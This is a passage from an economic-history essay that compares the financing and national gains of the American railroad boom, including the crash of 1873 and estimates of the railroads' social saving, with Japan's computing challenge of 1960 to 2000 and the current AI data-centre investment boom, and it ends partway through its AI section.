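The United States, like India, built its railroads with British technology and a good deal of European money. But American taxpayers, unlike India's, did not guarantee investors a dividend, so lenders carried most of the risk, and many lost heavily. The country as a whole gained, but economists' estimates of how much range from under 3 per cent of GDP to more than 25 per cent.

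### Jay Cooke and the crash of 1873

The American rail network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865, when the Civil War ended, to 70,000 in 1872. At the peak of the boom, companies spent $400 million a year on construction, nearly 5 per cent of GDP. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, which tells the story as a warning about AI, the historian Ahamed (2026) estimates that more than three-quarters of the money came from bonds, because the market for shares was still small. This made the boom more fragile than the British one of the 1840s. A British railway that earned too little could cut its dividend and keep running trains, but an American company owed fixed interest on its bonds and often went bankrupt if it couldn't pay.

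The largest project of the early 1870s was the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the Pacific coast. Its banker, Jay Cooke, had become famous during the Civil War by selling more than $1.6 billion of government bonds to small savers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How One Robber Baron’s Gamble on Railroads Brought Down His Bank*. Cooke agreed to raise $100 million for the railroad and offered its bonds to small savers too. The historian Richard White told the magazine that these buyers relied on the promises of "famous people they had trusted before".

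Cooke also needed European lenders, but they were losing interest. The Franco-Prussian War disrupted Europe's capital markets from 1870. The Rothschilds, who ran the largest bank in the world, would underwrite American railroad bonds only if the US government guaranteed them, which Congress would never have agreed to. British investors in Indian railways had a similar guarantee until 1869.

The lenders had good reason to be cautious. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 American railroad companies were paying dividends, and many had built lines that duplicated one another. In December the banker James Lees complained of money wasted on "railroads through deserts—beginning nowhere and ending nowhere". That year the public learned that the Union Pacific, one of the two companies behind the first transcontinental line, had used the construction firm Crédit Mobilier to inflate its costs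 and collect larger subsidies. Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), a history by two Federal Reserve officials, notes that the scandal made Congress much less willing to help other railroads, including Cooke's.

By the start of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of the track. He kept construction going with money from his own bank, including deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years American railroads had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds and had almost stopped building new lines.

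The losses spread well beyond the bondholders. The panic and the depression that followed ruined 121 railroads and 18,000 other businesses, and unemployment reached 14 per cent. The Freedman's Savings Bank, which held the savings of many formerly enslaved people, also failed after Cooke's brother Henry lent out its capital to try to save Cooke's bank. Cooke later made a second fortune from a silver mine in Utah.

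Railroads were probably not the only reason the depression lasted more than five years. In 1874 President Ulysses Grant vetoed a bill to put more money into circulation, and in 1875 Congress committed the government to returning to the gold standard. Liberty Street Economics leaves open whether this policy or the many bad investments did more to prolong the slump.

### Land from the government

The federal government granted railroads about 131 million acres of land, an area roughly a quarter larger than California, but did not guarantee their dividends. State grants bring the total to 176 million acres. Congress granted another 37 million acres, which companies later forfeited because they had not met the conditions. These figures are from *Land Grants for Railroads and Internal Improvements*, a chapter in a history of American public land law.

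Railroads sold the land to settlers, and some first borrowed against it with land bonds, which they planned to repay from the sales. Settlers also produced freight, so railroads had a reason to sell quickly, even at modest prices. The Northern Pacific had the largest grant, 44 million acres, and eventually received title to 39.9 million, according to Dudgeon (1962), in *Land Grants to Canals and Railroads*. The grant did not save Cooke, presumably because land on the northern plains was worth little until a railroad reached it.

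Land grants produced less of the network than their size suggests. The encyclopedia entry *Railroads, Federal Land Grants to (Issue)* estimates that federal land grants and loans led directly to the building of 18,738 miles of railroad, 8 per cent of the mileage companies built between 1860 and 1920. The grants came to about 7,000 acres for each of those miles. Congress ended the programme in 1871, after critics attacked it as a giveaway to businessmen.

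In return, the government was entitled to reduced rates on the railroads. The companies gave up 8 million acres in 1940 to end this obligation, according to The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded*, a website linked to a book by White. But critics complained that the companies delayed taking title to their land to avoid taxes, and that their delays in choosing it kept settlers off at least twice the area the companies were entitled to. An 1890 law took back land from railroads that had not built their lines. It disappointed many farmers because it recovered only about 2 million acres of the Northern Pacific's grant, the one they most wanted back.

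### Were the western lines too early?

White's *Railroaded* (2011) is a long attack on the transcontinental railroads, the lines that crossed the western half of the country to the Pacific. White called the acts that subsidised them "the worst laws money could buy" in *Fast Train to Nowhere*, a newspaper article from the same year.

White's first complaint is that insiders took the money. The men who controlled the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific, the two companies that built the first transcontinental line, set up construction companies and overpaid them to build it. The promoters kept the construction profits and left the railroads with the debts. The Nation's *Trains in Vain*, a review of White's book, lists the five partners in the Central Pacific's construction firm, who all became extremely rich. One was Leland Stanford, who later founded Stanford University. Some of the money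 went to politicians. In NPR's *How Trains Railroaded the American Economy* (2011), White defined corruption as trading "public favors for private goods".

The other complaint is that promoters built far ahead of demand. By 1890 Kansas had more miles of track than New York, with less than a third of the population. To create traffic, railroads attracted farm families to land too dry for farming, partly by spreading the theory that ploughing brings rain. In a talk reported in *Railroad hyperbole echoes all the way down to the dot-com frenzy* (2012), White said it would have been "much better" to wait 30 or 40 years to build. He thought a delay would have reduced overgrazing and corruption and given American Indians more time to adjust, though he admitted this was guesswork.

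The economic historian Bogart (2013), reviewing White's book, thinks its strongest charge is that the transcontinentals wasted capital, but does not think White has proved it. White would have to show that investors could have earned more elsewhere. Returns were falling in Europe in the late nineteenth century, and other researchers have found that British investors did better from foreign railways than from British ones. But that finding covers foreign railways in general, so the transcontinentals could still have been a bad investment.

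Bogart also objects that White counts some transfers as losses. When the government gives land to a railroad, the railroad gains what the public loses, and the country is no poorer overall. Shippers benefited too, since the average freight rate in 1890 was 42 per cent of its 1870 level. White suspects that the average fell partly because railroads were carrying more of the goods that had always been carried at low rates, but Bogart points out that White gives no evidence for this.

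White's argument is about the West. He implicitly accepts that eastern railroads such as the Pennsylvania were better managed, so a large national benefit from railroads would not by itself prove him wrong.

### Fogel's social saving

In 1964 the economist Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel Prize, estimated how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads. He used the social saving, the measure that Hawke later applied to rail passengers in England and Wales. For freight, the calculation in its simplest form is:

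social saving = (cost per ton-mile without railroads − cost per ton-mile by rail) × ton-miles carried

A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. As an invented example, suppose railroads saved half a cent on each of 50 billion ton-miles. The social saving would be $250 million, or about 2 per cent of a $12 billion economy, roughly the size of the American economy in 1890.

Fogel's actual result was 2.7 per cent of GDP, which is so small mainly because the country had good waterways. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) lists Fogel's rates as 0.63 cents a ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Boats were therefore cheaper than trains where there was a river, and the railroads' great advantage was over wagons. Taking a ton of wheat ten miles by wagon cost about as much as sending it 370 miles by train, so a farm far from water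 gained greatly from a nearby station. Fogel assumed that without railroads farmers would have abandoned the most remote land, and the lost value of this land makes up much of his total.

Fogel treated his figure as an upper limit because people would have shipped less if transport had cost more. He concluded that no single invention, not even the railroad, was essential to American growth. He also thought the Union Pacific was premature, as White later argued.

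Smith (2011), in another review of White's book, gives a popular version of Fogel's result: without railroads, the United States would have reached its income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March 1890. This three-month delay is hard to reconcile with a loss of 2.7 per cent, which would have taken about eight months to make up even if income per person had been growing by 4 per cent a year.

The estimate also leaves out some of the railroads' benefits. It covers the transport of farm products but not passengers, whose saved time was worth a great deal in Leunig's figures for England and Wales.

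### What railroads did for farmland

Economists cannot easily check Fogel's answer by comparing counties with and without railroads, because by 1890 railroads ran almost everywhere, and a new line can affect a county it never enters. The line might give the county's customers another supplier, for example, or shorten part of a route to a distant city.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, solved this problem by calculating each county's "market access". They built a database of railroads and waterways, linked by wagon routes, and found the cheapest way to send freight between each pair of counties. They then added up the people with whom each county could trade, giving less weight to those who were expensive to reach. A simplified version of the formula for county *c* is:

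market access of *c* = sum, over every other county *d*, of (population of *d* ÷ τ^θ)

Here τ is the cost of trade between the two counties, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. A new line anywhere in the country changes some of the cheapest routes, and the formula includes the effect on every county that uses them.

Between 1870 and 1890, farmland values rose substantially more in counties whose access to markets grew more. Donaldson and Hornbeck used this relationship to estimate that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60 per cent. Extra canals or better country roads would have made up little of the loss.

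The 60 per cent is a share of the value of farmland, so it can't be compared directly with Fogel's 2.7 per cent of national income. As a yearly loss, it comes to 3.2 per cent of GDP. The two methods therefore roughly agree, even though Fogel's starts from freight rates and the other from land prices.

Land prices are a useful measure of the benefits of railroads because land cannot move. Workers and investors can leave a county with poor transport, so competition for well-connected land should raise its price until landowners receive most of the benefit. This reasoning works only if everyone else in the economy earns exactly what they add to output.

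### Factories that were too small

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped that condition. They digitised manufacturing figures by county and industry from the US censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880, and found that manufacturers spent on average only about 80 per cent of their revenue on materials, labour and capital. They took the gap as a sign that manufacturing was smaller than it should have been, perhaps because firms charged high prices or could not borrow enough to expand.

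In a hypothetical example, a railroad gives a factory better access to customers, and the factory spends another $80 on workers, materials and machines to produce another $100 of goods. If those workers and materials would otherwise have been unused or outside the country, the economy gains $20 that appears neither in the freight bill nor in the price of land. If the factory took them from another American factory with the same margin, the country gains nothing, because the other factory's output falls by as much.

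The census figures suggest that railroads made manufacturing expand. Where a county's market access rose by one standard deviation more between 1860 and 1880, its productivity, measured as the surplus of revenue over costs, rose by 20 per cent more. Almost all of this gain came from using more inputs, as factories hardly improved at turning a given set of inputs into goods. Companies may have built railroads in counties that were already growing, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg also controlled for local construction. The result barely changed, so it depends mainly on changes in the network further away.

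They then used a model of trade between 2,722 counties to estimate national productivity in 1890 without railroads. If the population had stayed the same, productivity would have been 5.5 per cent lower. If the population had instead fallen until the remaining workers were as well off as they were with railroads, productivity would have been 26.7 per cent lower. In that case the population would have been 66 per cent smaller, not much larger than it was in 1840.

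The example above explains the gap between these figures. With a fixed population, the railroads mainly move workers and materials to counties where they add more to output. If immigration is allowed, the railroads also bring in workers from abroad, and everything those workers produce adds to the country's output.

Neither extreme is very realistic. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also tried removing only immigrants and their white American-born children, which makes the population a third smaller. Productivity then falls by 14 per cent. This seems more believable than 26.7 per cent, although some immigrants would surely have come without railroads.

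All these numbers depend on the gap between revenue and spending. The census covers manufacturing, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that farms had similar gaps. If farms had none, the estimated loss falls from 26.7 to 16.5 per cent, and if no industry had any, it falls to zero. The measured gaps are not unusually large, however, and American manufacturing had bigger ones in 1997.

### Why the estimates differ

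| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly loss without railroads in 1890, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra transport costs, including farmland that farmers would abandon | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lost income from farmland | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Lost surplus of revenue over costs | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | The same, with fewer people and less production | 26.7% |

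The first two estimates both count the value of farmland, so adding them together would count some losses twice. Fogel's figure can be added to the 5.5 per cent, which leaves out the cost of transport itself. The total is a loss of about 8 per cent, three times Fogel's figure. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's work also undermines his claim to have found an upper limit. If people respond to expensive transport by producing less, and the lost production would have been worth more than it cost to make, the country loses more than the extra freight bill.

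One of the higher estimates is appropriate for judging the United States' rank among the great powers, because rank depends mostly on total output and railroads helped the country become a much larger economy. But the 26.7 per cent figure does not mean that the average American would have been a quarter poorer without railroads, since much of it represents people who would have lived somewhere else, mostly in Europe.

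The model's results also give some support to White's view that many of the lines built in the 1880s were useless. In the model, productivity in 1890 would have been 9.9 per cent lower with only the railroads that existed in 1870, and 2.6 per cent lower with only those that existed in 1880. The lines built in the 1880s had therefore added much less to productivity by 1890 than those built in the 1870s, though they may have become more useful later, once more people lived near them.

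### Who captured the gains

The railroads kept little of the gain. In 1890 they earned 3.5 per cent on about $8 billion of capital, counting both profits and the interest they paid to bondholders. Mortgages at the time paid about 8 per cent on average. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the total return to the country was 48 per cent a year, and that the railroads captured 7 per cent of that return. Both numbers rely on the 26.7 per cent estimate. With the 5.5 per cent estimate instead, the total return is about 17 per cent and the railroads' share is about a fifth.

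Promoters could do much better than their companies because they took their profits during construction. Some of the $8 billion probably went to them rather than into building the railroads. If so, the railroads cost less than $8 billion to build, and the return on that cost was somewhat higher than 3.5 per cent.

Landowners were among the clearest winners, since more than half the value of farmland depended on railroads. These landowners included settlers, speculators and the railroads that held land grants. But a farmer near an eastern city could lose income when trains began to bring in cheaper western grain.

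Consumers gained from those cheaper goods. The economist Arthur Hadley wrote in 1885 that two generations earlier people had to eat wheat within 200 miles of where it grew, whereas Dakota wheat now competed with wheat from Russia and India. People abroad who bought American grain therefore gained too, and none of the three studies counts their gain.

Shippers paid lower rates on average, but railroads charged far more for some towns and goods than for others. Farmers' protests eventually led to a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. In *Escaping the Periphery*, Maggor argues that rate regulation was a form of industrial policy that controlled prices in the leading industry of the age to help manufacturing grow in the West. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, doubling railroad rates would have cut productivity across the economy by 8.7 per cent.

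Manufacturers presumably received much of the surplus that Hornbeck and Rotemberg measure, at least the part that came from high prices. The gain to workers is harder to establish because it depends on how railroads affected immigration. If they had no effect, workers would have been 33 per cent worse off without railroads. If railroads drew in enough immigrants to keep living standards no higher than they would otherwise have been, workers already in America gained nothing. Railroad work was also exceptionally dangerous, partly because companies thought air brakes and automatic couplers were too expensive.

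Native nations lost land to the railroads and to the farmers, miners and ranchers who followed them. The Lakota leader Sitting Bull and other warriors attacked the Northern Pacific's surveyors, and the US Army protected the builders with Gatling guns. Railroads also contributed to the near extinction of the buffalo. Native land claims limited the railroads' land grants in a few cases. For example, after a legal decision about Osage land in Kansas, officials deducted about 458,000 acres from the grants of two railroads. Estimates of the railroads' benefits based on land prices count the rising value of the land as a gain to the country but do not subtract what its previous owners lost.

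European savers financed much of the network, but most of its benefits stayed in America. Owners of American land gained as its value rose, and the growth of manufacturing added to American output. British and German lenders earned interest but suffered repeated defaults. Even bondholders who chose a sound company earned only the agreed rate, however valuable the farms and factories along the line became.

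## Japan's challenge to the United States in computing, 1960–2000

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States as the United States had overtaken Britain. Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, two of the fastest-growing industries of the time. Leading-sector theory implies that Japan should therefore have become the leading economy, but it never did. Its income per person reached about four-fifths of the American level in 1990 and then fell back. Ding considers this case particularly damaging to leading-sector theory. He seems to be right, but the case does much less to support his own theory.

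### What Japan led in, and what Americans predicted

Japan made more than half of the world's colour televisions by 1977. Its firms came to hold 76 per cent of the world market for dynamic random-access memory, the chips that store the data a computer is working on. Between 1984 and 1990 American firms lost market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics. In computers, the United States had a trade surplus with Japan in 1980 and a $6 billion deficit by 1988. Ding also cites an industry yearbook in which Japan's share of world computer production exceeded the American share in 1990.

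American officials and academics wrote a series of alarmed reports. A commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology conducted 550 interviews and visited more than 200 companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In *Made in America* (1989), it concluded that the United States was losing out to Japan in eight manufacturing sectors, including consumer electronics, semiconductors and computers. A year later, the Department of Commerce assessed twelve emerging technologies and projected that the United States would trail Japan in most of them before 2000.

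Many people then predicted a change in world power. Clyde Prestowitz, a former US trade negotiator, called Japan "the undisputed world economic champion". Henry Kissinger thought Japan would inevitably become a major military power. In a 1990 New York Times poll, 58 per cent of Americans said that Japan's economic power threatened their security more than the Soviet Union's military power did.

Scholars supported these predictions with history. Paul Kennedy likened the United States to Britain a century earlier. William Thompson compared the growth of leading sectors in the major economies, found that Japan's had grown faster than America's from 1960 to 1990, and named Japan the main challenger for world leadership. The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg saw a striking parallel between Japan's strategy in electronics and Germany's rise in synthetic dyes. That parallel suggested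 that Japan might fall short, since even with its dominance in dyes, Germany had not overtaken Britain in output per worker.

The usual advice was to copy Japanese institutions. Some admired the keiretsu, large groups of linked companies. Others credited the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which coordinated support for chosen technologies.

### How close Japan came

Japan's total factor productivity rose from half the American level in 1955 to 95 per cent of it in 1991. The table gives Ding's figures for Japan when it was closest to the United States and some years later.

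| | At its closest | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person (US = 100) | 81 (1990) | 73 (2007) |
| Total factor productivity (US = 100) | 95 (1991) | 83 (2009) |
| Share of world manufacturing output | Almost 20% (early 1990s) | About 10% (2010) |

The American share of manufacturing output was about 20 per cent at both dates. Japan's total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991, but by only 0.2 per cent a year in the 1990s, known as the lost decade. Japan would probably have passed the United States if it had kept up the earlier pace for a few more years.

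Japan's economy stalled even though the country still dominated some new industries. In 1997, well into the lost decade, it made 95 per cent of the world's DVDs and all of the liquid crystal panels used in computer monitors. Dominating new industries was not enough to make Japan the leading economy.

Ding is more cautious about how far the case supports his diffusion theory, and describes the support as muted. A country can fail to overtake another for many reasons, so Japan's failure cannot confirm any particular account of how one country overtakes another.

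### Solow's remark

For a long time, computers did not seem to be helping the United States either. The economist Robert Solow gave the best-known statement of this puzzle in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding). American firms had been buying computers for more than two decades, yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s.

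US productivity growth rose about eight years later. Output per hour had grown by roughly 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, and from 1995 it grew at nearly twice that rate for about a decade. Ding explains the delay in the same way as that of electrification, which took about forty years to raise factory productivity. At each stage of computing, firms had to buy equipment and then reorganise their work around it. In the 1960s, they used large mainframe computers for a few tasks, such as printing bank statements and managing airline reservations. By the early 1980s, a personal computer costing $3,500 could replace a $10,000 word processor and also keep a company's books. In the 1990s, the internet connected these machines and made possible new kinds of business, such as online shops.

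In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, Ding acknowledges that such delays have probably become a little shorter over time. How much shorter depends on the starting point, since the surge came about 50 years after the first general-purpose electronic computer, which the US Army funded during the Second World War, but only about 25 years after the first microprocessor, in 1971.

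### Where Japan fell behind

In an interview with The Wire China, Ding called the computer the key general-purpose technology of the period and said that Japan fell far behind in using it. In his thesis, he gives evidence that the American lead over Japan in computer use widened during the 1990s and that South Korea also overtook Japan, although Korean firms had contributed less to inventing computer systems. He also notes that Japanese productivity growth stayed concentrated in a few industries until after 2000, while American growth spread to many more after 1995.

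Total factor productivity accelerated about as much in Japan as in the United States in the industries that made information technology, but Japan fell far behind in the industries that used it heavily. Services accounted for much of the gap. In the United States, services that relied on information technology added a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the first half of the 1990s and more than 1.2 points in the second half. In Japan, their contribution fell from just over 0.6 points to less than 0.2.

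This is strong evidence that the United States pulled ahead after 1995 much more by using computers than by making them. Like Japan, European countries kept up with the United States in producing information technology but fell behind in using it, which makes it less likely that the American advantage came from a problem peculiar to Japan.

Japan partly caught up after 2000, when productivity gains spread to more industries that used computers. Ding puts the delay at five years or more.

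### Software engineers

Ding attributes the difference mainly to skill infrastructure. American universities made computer science a separate discipline early, and the number of undergraduate degrees they awarded in it more than tripled between 1979 and 1989. Stanford set up a computer science department in 1965, and the University of Tokyo did so in 1991. Japan's professional society for computing revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time following American revisions made six years earlier.

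Japan's education ministry controlled universities closely, and rivalries within the bureaucracy kept universities from finding other funding. Their budget for facilities was no higher in 1992 than in 1975. Much of the country's computing talent worked in corporate laboratories, which had few links with universities. American state governments, by contrast, were free to encourage public universities to work with local industry.

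Immigration also helped the United States. Ding cites an estimate of how many new graduates and immigrants joined each country's pool of computing specialists each year. The American inflow was 68 per cent larger than Japan's in 1995 and nearly three times as large in 2001.

These numbers are less favourable to Ding's argument than they look. The United States had about twice as many people as Japan but an inflow of specialists only 68 per cent larger, so Japan was adding more specialists per person in 1995, just as American productivity began to surge. The United States was ahead per person by 2001, which is too late to explain the start of the surge. The estimate probably overstates immigration to Japan, and it does not measure the quality of training or the number of specialists already at work. Even so, it does not show that Japan was short of new specialists when the surge began. A shortage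 of engineers would also not easily explain why the contribution from Japanese services fell in the late 1990s.

Ding's 2024 book adds a statistical test of the link between a country's skill infrastructure in software engineering and its adoption of computers. The test uses a broader sample of countries, including many that were never great powers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, value it as a check on whether the theory applies beyond the historical cases. However, the test covers only the step from skills to adoption, not whether wide adoption makes a country the leading economy, and few countries could ever have provided evidence on the latter. An association between skills and adoption would also not by itself show which came first, because wide adoption of computers gives a country good reason to train more programmers.

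### Could the leading sector have changed?

Some political scientists defend leading-sector theory by arguing that the decisive industry changed. In their account, Japan won the leading sectors of the 1980s, but the United States won the next one, software and microprocessor design. They call the industry's new structure "Wintelism", after Microsoft's Windows and the chipmaker Intel. Specialised firms that controlled a technical standard replaced big companies that made whole computers, and American institutions suited this arrangement better than Japanese ones did.

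Ding replies that a country can have the largest producers of a technology without getting most of the economic benefit. Microsoft and Intel often kept their plans secret, which made it harder for other industries, such as car makers, to build on their products. The figures for services support him, since much of the American gain came from businesses that bought software and chips. However, leading-sector theorists had always said that a country must keep finding the next leading sector, so they did not invent their explanation just to excuse the result. Its weakness is that scholars could make it fit almost any outcome by choosing the decisive industry after they knew who had won.

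Another explanation credits the American military, which paid for much of the early work on computers and semiconductors. Ding answers that commercial buyers soon mattered more. By 1955, demand for Bell's transistors from two telephone networks was nearly ten times that from all military projects combined. He adds that Japan later dominated many of the same industries despite the American military's early support. But he reports that, from the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency helped create the leading university centres in computer science, which then passed their skills to other universities. If universities were as important as Ding says, the military deserves a good share of the credit.

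### The yen, the crash and the chip agreements

Ding's case study concentrates on technology and institutions and leaves out much of what happened to the Japanese economy in these years. In September 1985 the governments of the five largest market economies agreed to push down the dollar. The yen doubled in value against the dollar in just over two years, which made Japanese exports much more expensive abroad. This was a serious problem for manufacturers, but it can't have stopped Japan's rise by itself, because productivity kept growing quickly until 1991.

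The yen's rise probably did more harm indirectly. The Bank of Japan cut interest rates to protect the economy from it, and cheap credit helped drive up the prices of shares and land. Share prices began to collapse in 1990 and had fallen by more than half by 1992. Land prices followed. Companies spent years paying off debts, and banks kept lending to weak borrowers to avoid admitting losses.

The crash fits the timing of Japan's stall better than computers do, because Japanese growth slowed at the start of the 1990s, several years before computers began to speed up American growth. A slump can also lower measured productivity, because firms keep workers and machines that they are not fully using. And if banks were propping up failing firms at home, services sheltered from foreign competition would have suffered more than electronics exporters, which is roughly the pattern Ding attributes to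 computers. The crash does not explain why American productivity accelerated after 1995, or why Europe also fell behind in using information technology. Most plausibly, the crash ended Japan's catch-up, and wider use of computers then helped the United States widen its lead.

The chip agreements matter less for the economy as a whole, because they affected an industry that was important but made up a small part of national output. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling semiconductors below cost and to let foreign firms sell more chips in its market, and the two governments signed a further agreement in 1991. The agreements also raised the price of memory chips, which hurt American computer makers and their customers. American users had also benefited from Japan's success, since cheaper chips lowered the cost of computerising.

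### Was Japan ever big enough?

David Kang, an international relations scholar and another of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, thinks that Japan was never likely to catch up, whatever it did with computers, mainly because its population was too small. He puts Japan's population in the 1990s at 130 million and that of the United States at 350 million, and calculates that Japan would have needed three times the American income per person to match America's total output. His American figure is too high. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so Japan would have needed about twice the American income per person, which was still far out of reach.

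Kang's other reason is culture, by which he means a country's worldview, politics, institutions and sense of urgency. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3 per cent, which Kang considers normal, it would have reached about $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion. He blames the slow growth on a comfortable country that put off reforms and kept the same party in power. He also sees a sign that Japan turned inward in the number of Japanese studying in the United States, which fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023.

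This part of the argument is weaker. Most of the evidence comes from after 2000, when Japan had already stalled, so complacency could be a result of stagnation as much as a cause. Three per cent is a demanding standard for a rich country whose working-age population has been shrinking since the mid-1990s. The two explanations also partly overlap, because a definition of culture that includes institutions covers the rigid universities that Ding blames.

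Kang draws a different lesson for China, which has four times America's population and could match its total output with only a quarter of its income per person. Kang also challenges Ding with one of Ding's own figures, that rising total factor productivity produced 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. To Kang, this suggests that China's rise depends on more than additional workers and machines.

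Ding replies that population is the wrong test of power, because a large population also costs a great deal to feed, care for and police. He prefers a measure that combines total GDP with GDP per person. By that measure, Japan ranked among the top six powers and was a real challenger. In the first half of the 1990s, its total GDP reached 71 per cent of the American level and its GDP per person about 85 per cent. China's total GDP is now around 65 per cent of America's, and China is further behind in efficiency. Ding concludes that China has further to go than Japan did at its peak.

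The two figures for Japan cannot both be based on the same prices. A country with half America's population and 85 per cent of its income per person would have a total GDP of about 42 per cent of the American level, not 71 per cent. The 71 per cent figure presumably converts yen into dollars at market exchange rates, which the strong yen inflated, while the 85 per cent figure adjusts for Japan's high prices. The choice of method matters even more for China, where prices are low. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market rates, as Ding says, but it is already larger when adjusted for prices.

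Kang is therefore right that China has largely escaped the limit on size that Japan faced. But the Japanese case is still relevant because Ding is asking about productivity, and Japan came within 5 per cent of the American level with half the people. China is much further behind, with income per person at about a sixth of the American level at market exchange rates and roughly a third after adjusting for prices.

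## AI data centres measured against the railroads

Training and running AI models takes large buildings full of specialised chips. A 200-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American homes. American companies are building so many of these data centres that economists and journalists often compare the boom with the railroad boom. The two booms have been roughly the same size so far as a share of the economy. They differ much more in how long the assets last, how the builders pay for them and which countries receive the money.

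### How large each boom was

Estimates of investment in American railroads range from just over 2 per cent of GDP to nearly 5 per cent, mostly because they cover different years. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a study of the period before the Civil War, when railroad investment rose from 0.2 per cent of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 per cent in 1854. Ahamed estimates that construction of the larger network of the 1870s and 1880s averaged about 2.5 per cent of GDP and reached nearly 5 per cent at the height of the boom, just before the crash of 1873.

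*Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution by the Columbia University economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), gives the largest estimate for AI, which is $10.3 trillion of spending between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion ($2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment), so a gigawatt costs about $41 billion. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, which at that price comes to $7.5 trillion. The rest of the total is early spending on projects that will open after 2032.

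This is a scenario, and it has already changed a good deal. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of GDP. The September version assumes that companies will never finish another 227 gigawatts of planned capacity, about 43 per cent of the pipeline. If they cancel more, the total will be smaller.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle increased their combined capital spending from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to company accounts compiled in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Those four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Oracle's forecast of $65 billion brings the total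 to about $800 billion, or 2.5 per cent of American GDP.

That percentage is too high as a measure of American AI investment, because the companies' totals include Amazon's warehouses and everything they build abroad. The research group Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of the big cloud companies' spending takes place in the United States, which would reduce the figure to about 1.8 per cent. Including spending by smaller data centre owners would raise it slightly. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reported that the research firm TS Lombard expects American spending on AI and data centres to reach about 2 per cent of GDP in 2026.

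In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) get a lower figure from national statistics for mid-2025. They conclude that the boom is not particularly large by historical standards, since Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s was more than five times as large relative to GDP. But the five companies' spending has roughly doubled since mid-2025.

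| Estimate | Years | Items included | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1854 (peak) | Railroad investment | 2.6% |
| Ahamed | 1870s and 1880s (average) | Railroad construction | 2.5% |
| Ahamed | Early 1870s (peak) | Railroad construction | Nearly 5% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Mid-2025 | US data centres with equipment, and factories for IT products | 1% |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2025 | All capital spending by five firms, worldwide | 1.2% |
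| TS Lombard | 2026 (forecast) | US data centres and other AI infrastructure | About 2% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2025–2032 (forecast average) | US data centres, power infrastructure and computing equipment | 3.63% |

The AI boom of 2026 is therefore close to the railroads' average and well below their peak. Headline claims that it is the largest in American history rely on forecasts for later years. None of the forecasts in the table comes near the 8 or 9 per cent reached during Britain's Railway Mania.

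The railroad and AI figures also treat equipment differently. Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad estimate, an average of 2.24 per cent of GDP for 1870 to 1890, leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), he told Brookings that the estimate may be too low for that reason, and that he had to assemble his historical figures on different bases. Chips are to a data centre roughly what locomotives are to a railway line, and they make up most of the AI total. Without computing equipment, his AI scenario comes to about 1.2 per cent of GDP a year, about half the railroad figure. The AI total with computing equipment is the right measure of how much money investors have at risk, while the total without it is a better measure of how much long-lived infrastructure the country will have at the end.

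### What would be left after a bust

Many investors lost money on railroads, electric utilities and telecommunications, but the public could still use the track, power stations and cables. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that AI may not leave the public a similar benefit, and gives two reasons.

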